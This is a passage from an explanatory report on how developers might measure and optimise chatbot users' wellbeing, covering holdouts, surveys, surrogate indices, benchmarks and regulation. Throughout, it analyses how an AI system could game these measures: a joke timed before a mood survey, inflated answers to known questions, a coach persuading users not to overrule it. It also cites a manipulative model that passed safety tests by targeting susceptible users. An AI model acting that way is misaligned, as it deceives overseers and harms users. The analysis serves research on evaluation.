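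The last column depends on how directly each measure reflects wellbeing and how easily a system could distort it. Sentiment in tweets mostly identified prosperous counties, so a sudden change in it justifies little more than an investigation. Language models are better at recognising an event in a transcript, such as a chatbot endorsing a delusion, than at judging how the user's life is going. A developer could reasonably block a release over such events. Surveys and experience sampling collect people's own reports, and can support a choice between two major versions if the developer assigns users at random. Sensing models did little better than guessing in years they were not trained on.

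No measure in the table is ready to be used to train a widely used chatbot, because training would reinforce any of these ways of raising the score without improving wellbeing.

### Designs that make false gains harder

An operator can keep a random group of users, called a holdout, on an older version for months. Comparing other users with this group keeps the company from mistaking a seasonal trend for a benefit of the new version. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities have learned from long experiments. In one, Facebook switched off some of its penalties for low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

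The experts considered such reversals rare. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the results at two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results at two months. However, the exceptions often involve content quality, and sycophancy may be similar, because it also pleases people at first. The platforms measured use and revenue, so effects on wellbeing may reverse more or less often.

A holdout does not show whether the new version changed people's lives or only their standards and how they answer questions. If the company keeps updating the new version, the comparison shows the combined effect of all the updates. A holdout can also be hard to justify. OpenAI estimated that an October 2025 update reduced replies that fell short of its mental-health guidelines by 65% to 80%, and a holdout would have denied some vulnerable users that improvement.

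If outsiders run the survey, a developer can't tune the system to particular questions or send the survey after a pleasant exchange. Suppose an assistant has learned to raise the answers to ten known questions by 1 point each. If outsiders draw ten questions at random from a bank of 100, on average only one of the known questions will appear, and the survey score will rise by 0.1 points instead of 1. Users who have come to expect less from life would still give higher answers to most questions, and unhappy users might still ignore the survey.

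However, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that people cannot properly understand a system without knowing its metrics, while accepting that publishing a metric can make it easier to game. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a simulation of regulated companies, recommends choosing partly at random which companies to inspect while keeping the rules public. The equivalent here would be to publish the question bank and the scoring method, and hide only which questions are asked, when, and of whom.

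Outsiders may also depend on the company for data. In Anthropic's pilot with three research groups, the contracts limited the company's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But privacy reviews made it impractical for the researchers to refine their questions on real conversations, so they practised on a public dataset instead. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's users.

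Asking users again weeks later limits what a system can gain from a cheerful goodbye or a brief lift in mood, and gives effects time to develop. According to Sigerson's experts, a change in how a social media platform ranks content reaches half of its eventual effect on daily use in about a month. If half of the remaining effect then appears each month, a two-week experiment captures about 28% of the final effect and a three-month one about 88%. Asking later does not reveal whether users' standards have lastingly changed, and more people will have dropped out by then.

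The results may also come too late to be useful. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) notes that wellbeing changes slowly while developers optimise AI systems quickly. At five major updates a year, OpenAI's pace with GPT-4o, the results of a six-month survey would arrive after two newer versions had replaced the one being assessed.

A developer could also require several different kinds of measures to improve at once. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends this because several metrics are harder to game than one, and advises against merging them into a single score. A chatbot that gets people to write more cheerfully may raise both a sentiment score and a language model's rating of the same transcript, but it won't change what their friends report. One that persuades lonely users to expect less could raise both life satisfaction and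 daily mood, so at least one measure should record something like time spent with friends. Requiring every measure to improve also blocks some real improvements. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain on each of three measures, and their errors are independent, the chance of detecting all three gains is only 51%.

A company can put less pressure on a measure by using it only to limit harm. It might refuse to release any version that makes more than a set share of users noticeably worse off, and give no credit for doing better than the limit requires. Developers then have no reason to push the score to the extremes, where proxies tend to fail. But they can still appear to meet the limit without actually meeting it. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) simulated platforms that could disguise harmful content so that an audit scored it as less harmful. With measured harm limited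 to 20%, the most profitable strategy was to show users only harmful content. When the audit used a metric designed to account for the disguise, the harmful share fell to about 12%. The simulation assumed that disguises work, so it shows how badly a limit can fail but doesn't estimate how often that happens.

Separate reporting for the worst-off users stops gains among others from hiding their losses. *PROXIMA* (2026) presents a method for checking the proxies that companies use in online experiments. It looks for groups in which a proxy gives the wrong signal even though it works well overall. An auditor should choose the groups in advance and compare each with the same group on the older version. Otherwise, measurement noise will look like recovery. If average life satisfaction is 7 and the question has a reliability of .67, people who answered 3 at the start will average about 4.3 the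 next time even if nothing in their lives has changed. Separate reporting also fails if the worst-off users stop answering.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Because following people up is slow, researchers sometimes predict late outcomes from early ones. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measurements into one prediction. The method needs two sets of data. The first records both early and late outcomes, and researchers use it to fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones. The second comes from a randomised trial that has recorded only the early outcomes. Researchers apply the formula to everyone in the trial, and the difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups is the estimated long-term effect.

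Suppose past data give this formula, with mood and evenings per week measured after two weeks:

predicted life satisfaction after a year = constant + 0.3 × mood + 0.2 × evenings with friends

If a new chatbot raises mood by 0.2 points and reduces evenings with friends by 0.1, the estimated effect after a year is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.04 points.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They could estimate the programme's average effect on employment over nine years using only employment in the first year and a half. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the full nine years of data. Matching that precision with the nine-year data would take about 2.4 times as many people.

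The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that the groups in the trial do not differ systematically before treatment, which random assignment guarantees. The second, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. If so, among people with the same early measurements and background, knowing who received the treatment would not help predict the late outcome. The third, comparability, is that the same early results lead to the same late results in both datasets. Researchers cannot test surrogacy with only these two datasets.

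Optimisation can break both surrogacy and comparability. A chatbot trained to raise the index might learn to tell a joke just before the two-week mood question. If mood rises by 1 point, predicted life satisfaction rises by 0.3 points, although nobody's life will be better in a year. In past data, people in a good mood usually had lasting reasons for it, but many of the chatbot's users are in a good mood only because of the joke. One of Sigerson's experts described a similar failure, which the paper calls "metric gaming". A team finds that engagement at 7 days has predicted engagement at 60 days, then raises the 7-day figure by sending a notification every seven days.

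The prediction can also fail when nobody is trying to raise it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden causes shared by the early and late outcomes can make the surrogate index overstate an effect. For example, people with more free time may use a service more both now and later. In the worst case, the early outcome improves while the late one declines.

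*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives a more encouraging result. With more than a month of data, an index estimated an effect on 18-month revenue about as well as the actual revenue did. Policies chosen to raise short-term revenue directly did not detectably beat the existing one. The comparison between policies based on the index and those based on true revenue had little statistical power.

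Sigerson's experts preferred to learn the formula from past randomised experiments, but this requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few companies have that many. Chance can also create a false relationship between early and late effects. If a company splits its users at random and changes nothing, a group that happens to contain more happy people will score higher both early and late. Across many such splits, the early and late differences will correlate even though the company caused none of them. Researchers can avoid this by dividing each experiment's users in two and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

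A developer could therefore use a surrogate index to choose which versions to put through a long trial, but would still need some long trials to check the index.

### Proposals to optimise for wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose an optional wellbeing mode in which users would choose the assistant's role. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks along with the user, and a "coach" challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. Any training on follow-up answers would treat helpfulness, truthfulness and support as separate targets and set limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

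One could object that better product design would make changes to training unnecessary. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would keep working against such design features. That is plausible, but a developer could also train a model to be less sycophantic by penalising sycophantic replies, without measuring users' wellbeing.

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes flourishing as a main test of whether AI is succeeding. Its framework covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Its measure, Return on Flourishing, compares how much an AI system improves these areas with the resources and risks involved. A gain in one area could not make up for an unacceptable loss in another. If an AI system raised workers' incomes but destroyed their friendships, it would fail even if the average across all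 six areas went up.

They do not think their framework is ready to serve as an AI system's reward. Nobody has calibrated its weights or tried it in the field, and they want people to decide democratically what it should include. The framework also requires an estimate of how people would have fared without the AI system, so it still needs large randomised trials.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) likewise calls for signals that follow people over months and years, without replacing immediate preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare. It asks developers to work out when short-term and long-term aims support each other and when they conflict.

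### Testing the model's behaviour instead

Benchmarks avoid the difficulty of measuring people's lives by testing how a model behaves. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 809 metrics, each for a single behaviour, such as recommending professional mental-health support. For each metric, a language model writes three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model plays the user over several turns, and a third judges whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

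The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning, often because they did a student's thinking for them. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep chatting only 1.7% of the time. The simulated users pushed the models towards these failures, so the figures do not measure how common the failures are in ordinary use.

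Experts agreed with the judge's verdict in 80.5% of assessments. In a separate check, an outside panel's majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases, although on some metrics the panel's members agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance.

ImpactBench is practical as a release gate. A developer can run it before anyone uses the model, it exposes no private conversations, and the model cannot change the standards or moods of simulated users. But MIT Media Lab states that the scores do not directly measure effects on users, and that passing a test for supporting agency does not show that anyone becomes more autonomous. The link between scores and effects on users needs testing for each behaviour. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions of the model might well have failed some of these metrics, yet they made no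 detectable difference to emotional health. Models can also learn to pass tests while still misbehaving. The manipulative model that Williams and colleagues trained looked normal on standard safety tests because it misbehaved only with susceptible users.

### Paternalism, surveillance and who defines a good life

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when, if ever, an AI system may resist what a user wants for the sake of that user's longer-term flourishing, and what should happen when the system and the user disagree about what that flourishing is. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, hear the reasons for any disagreement and keep the final say. They concede that default settings and labels can still steer people, and want developers to audit these too.

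This is a good answer for someone who asks a coach to help them stop gambling. It is weaker if the developer trains the coach on later outcomes, because a persuasive coach could learn to talk users out of overruling it. Voluntary use also limits the evidence, because people who choose to be challenged may benefit more than others would. Good results in the mode would therefore not justify making it the default.

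Critics also object that following people's wellbeing over months is a form of surveillance. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little as possible, and only from people who have agreed. The measures differ greatly in how much they collect. A trial with 20,000 volunteers involves 0.02% of the users of a service with 100 million, whereas scoring everyone's messages involves all 100 million. The cheapest measures for a company can be the most intrusive for its users. Training makes the problem worse, because the developer has to link each person's later answers to what the chatbot told them.

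A company that optimises for wellbeing must decide what wellbeing is. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a council of outside experts that will help the company "define and measure well-being", while OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions. Anderson and colleagues would require companies to disclose what each mode optimises for. Disclosure would let users who disagree with a company's definition switch to another product, but it wouldn't give them a say in the definition.

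Publishing separate scores for affect, life satisfaction and purpose would leave more of the judgement about how to weigh them to users and regulators. Setting limits on harm also requires less agreement than setting a wellbeing target. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists disagree about what makes a life go well, but they can usually agree that a chatbot should not worsen a psychotic episode.

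### Standards, laws and company tests

The engineers' association IEEE (2020) publishes IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how AI and other autonomous systems affect human wellbeing. It draws on established wellbeing indices and consultation with the people affected. Organisations can use it to guide product development, manage risks, assess performance and identify unintended users and effects. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in their paper *IEEE 7010*, present the practice as a response to AI's mixed effects on people. Van der Maden and colleagues say it remains unclear whether existing measures are good enough and what optimising for them would do. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* aims to continue the work on IEEE 7010 and turn it into practical methods and metrics.

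China has gone further by making some monitoring of users a legal duty. A draft described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the duties. If a user seems excessively dependent, the provider must display reminders that the content is AI-generated. If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help. If a life is in danger, it must contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They need separate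 consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations.

These rules require providers to act when a user shows signs of distress, so there is no average for a provider to maximise. But a provider that detects fewer cases has less to do, and fines are at most 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. Detecting distress in individuals is also error-prone. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would be right about only 12% of the people it flagged. A false flag does little damage if it only leads to a suggestion to seek help, but it may do a lot if the provider calls the person's family.

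In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing models. Language models grade the replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, they judged the updated GPT-5 to be 97% compliant with OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 50% for the previous version. The graders' accuracy is hard to establish because clinicians agreed with one another about replies only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also uses the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a mistake in the guides could affect both. The tests grade the model's replies and do not measure how users fare afterwards.

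Anthropic also includes user wellbeing in its release tests, and reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well as its earlier models. The company is offering $5 million for independent wellbeing evaluations. It wants them to test for excessive caution as well as harm, and to check automated graders against human experts. Recipients will publish their tests for any developer to use. That makes the tests easier to criticise but also easier to train on, so an outside auditor would still need some that developers have never seen.
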